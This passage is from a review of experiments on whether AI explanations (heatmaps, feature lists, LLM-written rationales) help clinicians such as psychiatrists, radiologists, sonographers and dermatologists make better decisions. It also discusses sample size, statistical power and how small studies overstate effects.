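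Jacobs and colleagues studied how clinicians choose antidepressants when some of the recommendations they receive are wrong. They analysed answers from 220 clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose treatments for 17 hypothetical patients in random order, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. For example, one recommended venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines prefer other drugs for such patients.

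Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with one of three kinds:

- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- a list of four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation
- rules of thumb from experts, such as choosing a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia

Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated every option as 0, 0.5 or 1. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, and the table shows their scores with advice.

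| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when they received wrong recommendations explained with patient features. This was significantly lower than the 0.357 they scored without advice, and Jacobs and colleagues take it as a sign that explanations can make over-reliance worse. But the effect of the explanation has to be measured against wrong recommendations without one, where clinicians scored 0.298, and that difference was not statistically significant. The experiment provides good evidence that wrong advice is harmful, but only weak evidence that listing patient features increases the harm.

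Correct advice did not help much. Clinicians averaged 0.356 across all cases with advice, almost exactly what they scored without it, although the simulated model alone would have scored 0.667. They were also about equally confident whether the recommendation was right, wrong or absent.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a similar result, in which 41 doctors and pharmacists reviewed chemotherapy prescriptions. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports a more hopeful result from clinicians who diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, clinicians lost more confidence if they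 saw an explanation than if they saw the prediction alone, but the difference was uncertain enough that the researchers called for a larger study.

### When all the advice is right

Some experiments include only correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays. Every X-ray came with a correct diagnosis, which the researchers attributed either to an AI or to an experienced radiologist. Half of the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. A senior radiologist, not a model, had drawn the arrows, so they were an ideal explanation.

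With arrows, the internal and emergency doctors were right 5.7 percentage points more often, and the radiologists 3.4 points more often. Only the first gain was statistically significant, and the paper's title reflects this. However, Gaube and colleagues did not test whether the two gains differed, and the gains are close enough that they may not. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were already right on most cases. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help them considerably.

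A bigger problem is how the experiment measured accuracy. Participants said whether they agreed with a diagnosis that was always correct, so agreeing counted as being right. If arrows make doctors more willing to agree with any diagnosis, that would count as an improvement here. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, the team included wrong advice, and participants often failed to reject it.

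*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem. Strep throat is a bacterial infection that needs antibiotics, and clinicians on a video call can't take a swab to test for it. The experiment had 121 participants who offered remote appointments: 60 physician assistants, 48 physicians and 13 nurse practitioners. They first judged four patients using the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms. They then judged four others using a mock-up of an AI that examined photographs of the throat and always gave correct advice.

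The AI's advice came with one of three randomly assigned additions: figures on the AI's accuracy, a chart of how much features such as redness and pus had contributed, or examples of similar and contrasting throats. Participants identified 10% of the strep cases with the Centor score and 60% to 62% with the AI.

Little of this apparently huge improvement can be credited to the explanations. The AI display stated whether a patient was positive or negative, while the Centor display gave patients who had strep a likelihood of 11–17%, from which a clinician could reasonably conclude that they probably didn't have it. Every participant saw the AI's answer with something added to it, so the effect of the explanations is unknown. The Centor cases also always came first, and each percentage is based on only two strep patients per participant.

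The comparison between the three additions is fairer because participants were assigned to them at random. All three groups did equally well on patients with strep. On patients without it, people who saw example throats were right 90% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the chart of features.

Participants agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor score, but those who saw the accuracy figures or the chart of features reported trusting it less. These two groups sent 45% and 51% of healthy patients for a confirmatory test, compared with 30% under the Centor score. A clinic that adopted such a tool might therefore get better diagnoses but have to do more tests.

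### Explanations written by language models

Two recent experiments tested whether rationales written by language models help clinicians, and they came to different conclusions.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had 153 primary care doctors diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs. An image classifier suggested a diagnosis and was right about 79% of the time. Doctors saw either the suggestion alone or the suggestion with a heatmap, similar cases or a written explanation. The written explanations came from GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can process images. GPT-4V had not made the diagnosis, so its explanations gave plausible reasons for the classifier's answer but did not describe how the classifier had reached it.

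An AI suggestion alone raised the doctors' accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and a suggestion with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. However, doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations than with no AI.

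Xu and colleagues also report that wrong suggestions did the doctors little harm, which they attribute to medical expertise. But the doctors got only 11.5% of the diagnoses right without AI, so bad advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported a more positive result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans from a medical journal's picture quiz. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

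| | Single diagnosis | Five possible diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first answer) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw a single diagnosis, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the number of cases it diagnosed correctly from 15 to 16. If radiologists had copied its answers, that one extra case would account for 5 of the 7.2 points.

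Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. The reasoning still had an advantage when they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. They found no significant effect when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this restriction also removed cases in which the format might have mattered most.

They believe that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The last row of the table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. The list seems to have made the mistakes harder to recognise, perhaps because five named options look like a complete set and discourage people from thinking of a sixth.

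These two experiments suggest that the format of a written explanation matters, but neither provides good evidence that such explanations help clinicians catch errors, so they do not overturn the earlier results. Both used GPT-4-generation models, which newer models have far surpassed. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they may also write more convincing arguments for the mistakes that remain.

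### Strengths and limits of vignettes

The main strength of these experiments is that they can establish cause and effect. They also let researchers see how clinicians respond to errors without putting patients at risk. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners assessed skin lesions in fictitious patients with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong, and the researchers told them about the errors afterwards. Deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice about real patients would be unethical, and waiting for a good model to make mistakes on its own could take thousands of cases.

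Researchers can also plant errors in the explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses using an AI's suggestion and an explanation. The researchers had shuffled the reasons in the explanation, which serves the same purpose as showing a placebo heatmap.

Because many clinicians treat the same simulated patient, researchers can also measure how much the clinicians disagree. In the sepsis experiment, doctors' doses varied more when the recommended dose was higher than usual and less when it was lower. On a ward, each patient gets only one doctor's prescription, so this effect would be hard to see.

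Planting errors in the AI's advice exposes participants to far more errors than they would see at work. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the AI's advice came from a biased model. Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice partly because they worried that one or two errors in eight cases would make participants dismiss the adviser as incompetent. Jacobs and colleagues told participants that every recommendation came from a different model, so that one mistake would not make them distrust the rest. But clinicians normally use the same tool every day, and their opinion of it affects how carefully they check its advice.

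Vignettes also remove most of the pressure of clinical work. Researchers can impose a time limit, as in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, where doctors had two minutes for each case, but this does not reproduce the interruptions of a ward or the other patients waiting. Participants know that a mistake won't hurt anyone or lead to a complaint, so they may accept advice they would check at work, or ignore advice they would feel obliged to consider there, and the experiment can't show which.

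Clinicians also have less information in a simulated case than they would with a real patient. The doctors who diagnosed skin conditions could not examine the patient or ask about symptoms, and the doctors who treated sepsis could not watch how the patient responded to a dose. This may make an AI's advice seem more valuable than it would be in practice.

Most sessions take less than an hour, so they can't show what happens when people use a tool repeatedly. Over several months, clinicians might learn which patients a model gets wrong, and explanations might help them learn this. Clinicians might also stop reading the explanations after the first week.

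Finally, because the participants are volunteers, the results may not hold for clinicians who would never sign up, even though random assignment makes the comparison between conditions fair. In the antidepressant experiment, 44% of participants described themselves as very or extremely familiar with machine learning, probably a much higher share than among prescribers in general. Participants who were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Those who knew machine learning well may have been more sceptical, or some participants may have rushed through the questions and given themselves high ratings. A different mix of volunteers could therefore have changed how much the advice appeared to influence prescribing.

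## Image-reading studies with specialists

In a reader study, several clinicians interpret the same set of medical images under different conditions, such as with and without an explanation. The task is closer to everyday work than a written vignette, because radiologists and other imaging specialists often judge images of patients they never meet. Each clinician usually works under every condition, so researchers can see who does better with explanations and who does worse.

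### Estimating fetal age by eye

Nicolson and colleagues tested their fetal-age model with nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics, all working in the UK. In each of three stages, at least a day apart, the participants judged 65 images of fetal heads from pregnancies of 13 to 42 weeks. They worked alone in the first stage. In the second they also had the model's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks, and in the third they had the estimate and the explanation.

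| Average result | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

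The model's estimate cut the average error by a third. The explanation cut it by another 1.4 days, too little to distinguish from no effect with ten participants. Nicolson and colleagues had expected explanations to increase trust, which would increase reliance and so reduce errors. But neither changed significantly between the last two stages, and if anything, trust fell. Confidence was the only measure in the table that changed significantly when participants saw explanations, rising by just 0.06 points.

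The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so a participant who copied it every time would have beaten the group's average in every stage. In the last stage, participants ignored a better estimate from the model more than twice as often as they followed a worse one. Explanations could therefore reduce errors here just by persuading people to copy the model more often, which would be dangerous with a poor model.

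### Differences between the ten participants

With explanations, six participants became more accurate and four became less accurate. The changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. The table shows the five participants for whom Nicolson and colleagues describe changes in both error and agreement with the model.

| Change in average error | Answers within the model's range | Comment on the explanations |
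|---|---|---|
| 7.1 days better | 49% → 98% | Showed which area the model was looking at, which improved trust |
| 7.1 days better | 29% → 37% | Suggested where to look, but was sometimes completely wrong |
| 1.1 days better | 100% → 100% | Helped with the estimates |
| 0.4 days worse | 100% → 100% | Not very useful, since proof of the model's accuracy would be enough |
| 4.4 days worse | 97% → 69% | Lost interest in the model's opinion and stopped revealing its estimates |

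Of the participants in the first and last rows, one began to follow the model almost every time, and the other stopped looking at its estimates. The model was more accurate than either of them, so the one who followed it became more accurate and the other became less accurate. The two who already agreed with the model on every image had little room to change.

Nicolson and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted who would benefit, including age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI, but found none. With ten participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate link with experience.

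Participants who afterwards rated the explanations as more helpful tended to have improved more, with a correlation of 0.74. Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants knew whether the explanations were helping them. The participant whose error rose by 4.6 days was an exception, writing that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its conclusion. In the sepsis experiment, by contrast, doctors' ratings did not match how closely they followed the explained advice.

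### Practice and the order of the stages

Because the stages came in a fixed order, practice may account for some of the improvement. Nobody trains sonographers to date a pregnancy by eye, so the participants were learning a new skill, and people tend to improve quickly at first.

Participants may also have learned from the second stage, which showed them 65 images next to model estimates that were usually close to the truth. A participant who noticed that the model kept giving higher ages than they did could have raised their own guesses in the third stage without help from the explanations.

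The second participant in the table may be an example. Their error fell by 7.1 days, although they agreed with the model only slightly more often than before. They credited the explanations with showing them where to look, but practice could have produced the same improvement.

Practice could also explain part of the improvement between the first two stages. However, that improvement was much larger, and agreement with the model doubled at the same time, so the model's estimates clearly influenced the answers. There is no such evidence for the final 1.4-day improvement. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some participants may have felt more confident in the third stage only because they were doing the task for the third time.

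A second group could have shown whether the explanations helped by repeating the second stage instead of moving on to them. If that group had also improved by 1.4 days, the explanations would have added nothing, and if it had improved by three days, people would have done better without them.

### Neurosurgeons and brain tumours

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, largely avoided this problem by showing everything about one patient before moving on to the next. Between October 2021 and February 2022, they recruited 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, including trainees. They asked each participant to decide whether the tumour in each of 25 brain MRI scans was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. For every scan, the neurosurgeons gave one answer unaided, a second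 after seeing the model's prediction, and a third after seeing a heatmap. Any skill they gained during the session therefore affected all three answers about equally.

Participants averaged 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant. Six participants dropped out early, three of them after only two scans, and their scores count as much in the averages as those of people who judged all 25.

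Counting individual decisions avoids that problem and shows what happened when the model was wrong. The table gives the number of correct answers among the 759 decisions for which Jin and colleagues tracked changes.

| Correct answers | Model right (670 decisions) | Model wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 576 | 50 |
| After the prediction | 612 | 42 |
| After the heatmap | 616 | 43 |

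When the model was wrong, its prediction led neurosurgeons to abandon eight correct answers. The heatmaps produced a net gain of only one correct answer in these cases. Overall, neurosurgeons changed only 13 answers after seeing a heatmap, nine correctly and four incorrectly.

The design may have made the heatmaps look less useful than they were. By the time the neurosurgeons saw one, they had already committed to an answer twice, and people are often reluctant to abandon a judgment they have just made. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this. The order of conditions could therefore have hidden a benefit in their study, whereas it could have made one appear in the ultrasound study when there was none.

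Five neurosurgeons also gave interviews. They said the heatmaps could draw attention to small second tumours that a hurried reader might miss, and were most useful when the model disagreed with them. But the heatmaps did not show why an area mattered. One neurosurgeon called them "just pretty" and wanted the software to list findings such as swelling around the tumour, as a radiologist would. Another saw heatmaps that highlighted areas outside the tumour and decided not to trust the predictions, even if they turned out to be correct.

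Demand for explanations varied widely. Before each heatmap, Jin and colleagues asked whether the participant wanted to see it. Of the 35 neurosurgeons, 23 said yes for fewer than 30% of their scans, including five who never did, and seven said yes for more than 70%, including three who always did.

### More detail in breast cancer diagnosis

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested whether more detailed explanations are better. Their 28 participants were mostly radiologists and oncologists, who classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images without AI and then ten under each of four conditions, always in this order:

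- the AI's diagnosis
- the diagnosis and the probability of each of the three classes
- the diagnosis, the probabilities and the tumour's estimated location
- all of these, with the location split into areas of high and low confidence

Participants were more accurate with any version of the AI than without it. Compared with the display that gave only the diagnosis, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower when the display included the tumour's location and 6.8 points lower with the most detailed display. Both differences were statistically significant. The most detailed display also took longer to use, and participants found it harder to understand. Trust did not change significantly.

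Practice can't explain this drop, since it should have improved accuracy in the later conditions. Fatigue might, because participants saw the most detailed displays last. It is also unclear whether the ten images were the same in every condition. If they were not, a slightly harder set would make the explanation look harmful. With only ten images, a drop of 7.3 points is about three more wrong answers for every four participants.

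Another complication is that Rezaeian and colleagues had participants rate how much they agreed with the AI and choose a diagnosis themselves only if they disagreed. Even so, the experiment gives reason not to assume that extra detail is harmless. A wrong location can mislead people, and the model's diagnoses were right only 81% of the time in the researchers' tests.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by the same three researchers, also reports a web-based breast cancer experiment with 28 participants. The participants may well be the same people, so the paper should not count as independent confirmation.

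A larger experiment on mammograms avoided the problem of order by showing different displays to different groups of radiologists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions made them less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor method of generating them did not cause the failure.

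### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

A common complaint in these studies was that explanations did not match how clinicians think. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a model to avoid this problem. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images of skin lesions with features that specialists already use, such as thick branched lines or black dots at the edge. The model learned to find these features and diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two that suggest the disease. Its explanation named and outlined the features.

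In the reader study, 116 clinicians judged about 15 images each, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and then with its explanation as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles identified correctly, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

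Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased clinicians' confidence by 12% and their trust by 18%, but the average rating rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. The reported increases are larger because they are averages of the percentage change for each image, so a rating that moved from 2 to 4 counted as a 100% increase. Clinicians also agreed with the model slightly more often when they saw explanations. When the model was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 68%, although that increase could be due to chance.

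A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a more positive result. In it, 76 dermatologists judged 16 images with an AI's diagnosis and then the same images with explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase equivalent to about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

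The researchers suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time. The new model was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, whereas the earlier one showed every feature it detected. Participants also only had to diagnose, while those in the first study had to rate their confidence and trust too. The breast cancer results are consistent with the idea that a simpler display helps.

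But practice is again a possible cause, because participants always saw the explanations in the second round. The researchers reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That makes participants less likely to have remembered particular lesions, but they could still have become better at the task or more careful. The study had no group that judged the images twice without explanations.

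The follow-up also tracked where dermatologists looked, and found that they examined images more closely when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not they saw an explanation. Without explanations, their gaze stopped on an average of 19.6 points per image when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7, so the explanations did not reduce visual effort.

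### Real differences and chance

In both dermatology studies, the average hides a split like the one among the sonographers.

| Effect of adding explanations | More accurate | Less accurate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonographers (10) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Clinicians in the first melanoma study (116) | 52 | 34 | 30 |
| Dermatologists in the follow-up (76) | 34 | 20 | 22 |

Clinicians' scores can change between sessions even if explanations have no effect, because people do not give identical answers when they judge the same images twice. In the follow-up study, each image was worth 6.25 percentage points. If explanations had no effect and each dermatologist changed two answers between sessions for unrelated reasons, some would gain 12.5 points, some would lose 12.5, and others would stay the same. That result would look much like the last row of the table, so the row is not enough to show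 that explanations help some clinicians and harm others.

The sonographers' results are less vulnerable to chance because each average came from 65 images. Chance alone also can't easily explain the link between their results and their opinions of the explanations. So some of the variation among the sonographers is probably real, but nobody measured how much their errors would have changed without explanations.

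People also vary in how they respond to an AI's answer when it comes without an explanation. In the first melanoma study, the model's diagnosis alone made 77 clinicians more accurate and 31 less accurate. According to Nicolson and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2024) also found large differences in how AI assistance affects radiologists, with no clear way to predict who would benefit, even from years of experience. Yu and colleagues did not test explanations, so we can't tell from their results whether explanations make these differences larger or smaller. But because responses vary even without explanations, a mixed response to "explainable AI" is not necessarily a response to the explanation.

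Studies of explanations have also found little that predicts which clinicians benefit. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a special magnifier, benefited slightly more, with a correlation of 0.2. The follow-up measured experience in years and found no relationship. In the breast cancer study, age, gender and experience were unrelated to accuracy.

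### Different clinicians or unsuitable explanations

If much of the variation is real, one possible reason is that clinicians need different explanations. The neurosurgeons' requests support this, since some wanted a heatmap for every scan and others wanted none. Their ratings of the same heatmap's quality also typically varied by two to three points on a scale from 0 to 10. Jin and colleagues suggest that software could offer explanations on demand or adapt them to the user.

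Alternatively, the explanations may have suited clinical reasoning badly, and some participants may have coped with this better than others. None of the sonographers had used heatmaps to analyse images before. They usually work from measurements and anatomical landmarks, but the explanations relied on visual resemblance. One complained that the highlighted boxes often had nothing to do with the image being judged, and another could not understand why some examples came from completely different stages of pregnancy. Nicolson and colleagues think it may be better to find a format that most clinicians use in the same way, or to train them, than to design a different explanation for each person.

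Studies of radiologists reading prostate MRI also point to the format of an explanation as important. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. In a separate study, seven radiologists responded well to explanations based on familiar clinical features, and their scoring of the scans became more accurate. Both groups were small and the studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

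The melanoma studies are the best available test of whether explanations work better when they fit clinical reasoning, because theirs were designed to do so. Trust rose among the clinicians in the first study, though it had not among the sonographers, and accuracy improved in the follow-up. These results suggest that poor fit was part of the problem. But many participants still became less accurate, so responses varied even with a familiar format.

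One reason may be that there is no single form of clinical reasoning to match. In the first melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues compared the features that different clinicians chose to explain their diagnosis of the same lesion. The average overlap was low, at 0.28 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical choices), and the overlap between clinicians and the model was about the same, at 0.27. The sonographers also used a wide variety of features to estimate age.

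Poor fit is the better-supported explanation for the weak average results, because clinicians described specific faults that developers could fix. The case for personalised explanations is weaker because developers have little evidence so far about which clinician should get which explanation. Letting clinicians choose would avoid that problem, but the meal experiment showed that preferring an explanation doesn't prove that it helps.

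Researchers could test both ideas by giving the same clinicians two explanation formats on two separate sets of images, with the order varied. If the same people did better with the same format both times, personalisation would be worthwhile. If one format helped nearly everyone, developers could adopt it. If the people who benefited the first time were no more likely than others to benefit the second time, the apparent differences between clinicians would mostly be due to chance.

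## What a small sample of clinicians can show

Chance affects a group's average as well as individual scores. In the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, the average error fell by about 1.4 days when participants saw explanations as well as the model's estimates. The paper lists the change for each of the ten participants. In days, with a minus sign for improvement, the changes were:

−7.1, −7.1, −5.9, −2.8, −1.1, −0.2, +0.4, +1.2, +4.4, +4.6

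We can use these numbers to calculate how uncertain the average is and how many clinicians would be needed for a clearer answer. The calculations below are not in the paper.

### The average and its uncertainty

The changes add up to −13.6 days, an average improvement of 1.36 days. A single participant can shift this average a lot. It would fall to 0.7 days without one of the two participants who improved by 7.1 days, and rise to 2.0 days without the participant who got worse by 4.6 days.

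The standard deviation, which measures how widely the changes spread around their average, is 4.3 days. Dividing it by the square root of the number of participants gives the standard error, which is roughly how far the average of a sample this size tends to fall from the true average among similar clinicians:

**standard error = 4.32 ÷ √10 = 1.37 days**

With ten participants, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the average. Here the interval runs from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, and the p-value is about 0.35.

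This is a paired analysis, which compares each participant with themselves. Nicolson and colleagues instead used an independent test, which treats the two stages as if different people had taken part, and got a p-value of 0.6. The interval from that test would run from about 6.6 days better to 3.8 days worse. Some participants were much more accurate than others in both stages, and an independent test counts those differences as noise. The paired test suits the data better because the same ten people did both stages. The paper also uses paired tests for other outcomes, such as trust. The effect is not significant under either test.

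The model's estimate had reduced the average error by 7.8 days, and given the interval, the explanations almost certainly did not reduce it by that much again. They may have reduced it by another four days, which would be useful, or increased it slightly. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but if the order stayed fixed, it still couldn't separate the effect of explanations from that of practice.

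### How many clinicians a clear answer would take

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison, the approximate number of participants is:

**participants = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ effect)²**

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual threshold of significance, and 0.84, for 80% power. With a standard deviation of 4.32 days and an effect of 1.36 days, the formula gives 79. Allowing for the fact that researchers must estimate the standard deviation from the same data raises this to just over 80. The table gives the numbers for other effects, with the same allowance.

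| True reduction in error | Clinicians needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1 day | about 150 |
| 1.36 days | about 80 |
| 2 days | about 40 |
| 3 days | about 20 |
| 4.3 days | 10 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many clinicians. A study of ten clinicians can reliably detect only an effect of about 4.3 days or more, which is over half the effect of the model's estimate. If explanations really reduce the error by 1.36 days, a study of that size has about a 15% chance of finding a significant improvement.

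These figures are rough because ten people give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 7.9 days, so a study could need anywhere from about 40 to about 270 clinicians to detect a 1.36-day effect.

The figure of 1.36 days is also just what one small study happened to find, so there is no special reason to aim for it. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend planning around the smallest difference that would matter clinically. About 20 clinicians would be enough if obstetricians considered anything under three days irrelevant, but even 80 would be too few if one day mattered.

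### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

A result that is not statistically significant could easily have arisen without any effect, but often a useful effect could have produced it just as easily. The sonographers' results fit a true improvement of 2.7 days as well as they fit no improvement, because the average improvement observed, 1.36 days, is halfway between the two.

Nicolson and colleagues found no significant slowdown from explanations, which is much weaker than the claim in one of their headings that explanations did not slow participants. The average time per image rose from 17.2 to 19.6 seconds. The published figures give an interval for this change from 8.7 seconds faster to 13.5 seconds slower, and an increase of 13.5 seconds would make each image take nearly 80% longer. A paired analysis might narrow that range, but it would need each participant's times.

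Hillis and Schartz describe the same problem in a study where five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI. The difference in accuracy was 0.044 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.088. If a difference of 0.08 would matter to patients, the study can't establish whether the scans differ by an important amount or hardly at all. They therefore want researchers to report the interval as well as whether the result was significant.

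To show that explanations make no important difference, researchers have to decide in advance what counts as important, then get an interval that lies entirely within that limit. Suppose the limit is two days in either direction, explanations truly have no effect, and the standard deviation is again 4.3 days. Researchers would then need about 50 clinicians for an 80% chance of getting such an interval, and a study of ten would almost never get one.

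### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

With ten participants and a standard deviation of 4.3 days, the average change has to reach about 3.1 days to be significant. If the true effect is 1.36 days, even a well-run study of that size and spread can only find a significant improvement by overestimating the effect more than twofold. Some samples overestimate the effect by chance and others underestimate it, but only the large overestimates show a significant improvement.

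Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, measured this exaggeration by simulating large numbers of trials that each compared two groups. They knew the true effect, because they had set it themselves, and looked only at the trials with significant results. For an effect of medium size, the results were:

| Power | Average significant result, as a multiple of the true effect |
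|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 1.1 |

At 10% power, about one significant result in 18 pointed in the wrong direction. How much significant results overstate the true effect depends on the size of that effect and the study design, but *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* reports similar figures from its own simulations, including an overstatement of about 1.8 times at 22% power.

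Positive findings in research on explanations deserve the same caution. Spitzer and colleagues found a 7.2-point advantage for step-by-step reasoning, but it was only just significant. The confidence interval was so wide that a gain below about seven points would not have been significant. The true benefit may be as large as 7.2 points, but if it were only three or four, the experiment could have found a significant benefit only by overestimating it.

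Nicolson and colleagues also report that participants became less comfortable with using machine learning for this task in their own practice. Average agreement fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 (p = 0.046). This was one of several statements that ten people rated before and after the study, and the change only just reached significance. The drop may be real, but 0.8 points is probably an overestimate.

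Jaksic and colleagues recommend that researchers report every analysis and that editors ignore statistical significance when they choose papers. If journals published all small studies, the overestimates and underestimates would tend to cancel out.

### The cases are a sample too

Researchers usually want to know whether explanations will help with the next patient, which means generalizing beyond the particular images in their study. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates this problem with two titles for an imaginary brain-scanning paper. In the first, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak"; in the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but it needs evidence that the result would hold for other nouns and verbs.

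Hillis and Schartz point out that a paired t-test on each reader's overall score treats the cases as fixed. The paired calculation for the sonographers has this limitation, so its interval, from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, applies to similar clinicians looking at the same 65 images. An interval for other clinicians and other images would usually be wider.

Hillis and Schartz used the aorta study to calculate how much difference this makes. They assumed five radiologists and wanted 80% power to detect a difference in accuracy of 0.05.

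| Who and what the result should apply to | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| These five radiologists, other patients | 126 |
| Other radiologists, these patients | 166 |
| Other radiologists, other patients | 213 |

With six radiologists, the last figure fell to 170. With three, even 2,000 cases would not have been enough.

#### More clinicians or more cases

A simple formula shows why extra cases can't make up for a shortage of clinicians. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, divide the variation in an experiment into two parts. One is real differences between people. The other is noise in each person's answers, which shrinks as they complete more trials. With invented values for the ultrasound task, R clinicians and C cases, this gives:

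**variance of the average effect = (16 + 256 ÷ C) ÷ R**

The 16 is the variance in the true effect of explanations between clinicians, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 days. The 256 is the variance in the change on a single image around a clinician's average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 16 days. The square root of the result is the standard error.

| Clinicians | Cases | Judgments in each condition | Standard error |
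|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 2.19 days |
| 10 | 65 | 650 | 1.41 days |
| 10 | 650 | 6,500 | 1.28 days |
| 40 | 65 | 2,600 | 0.71 days |

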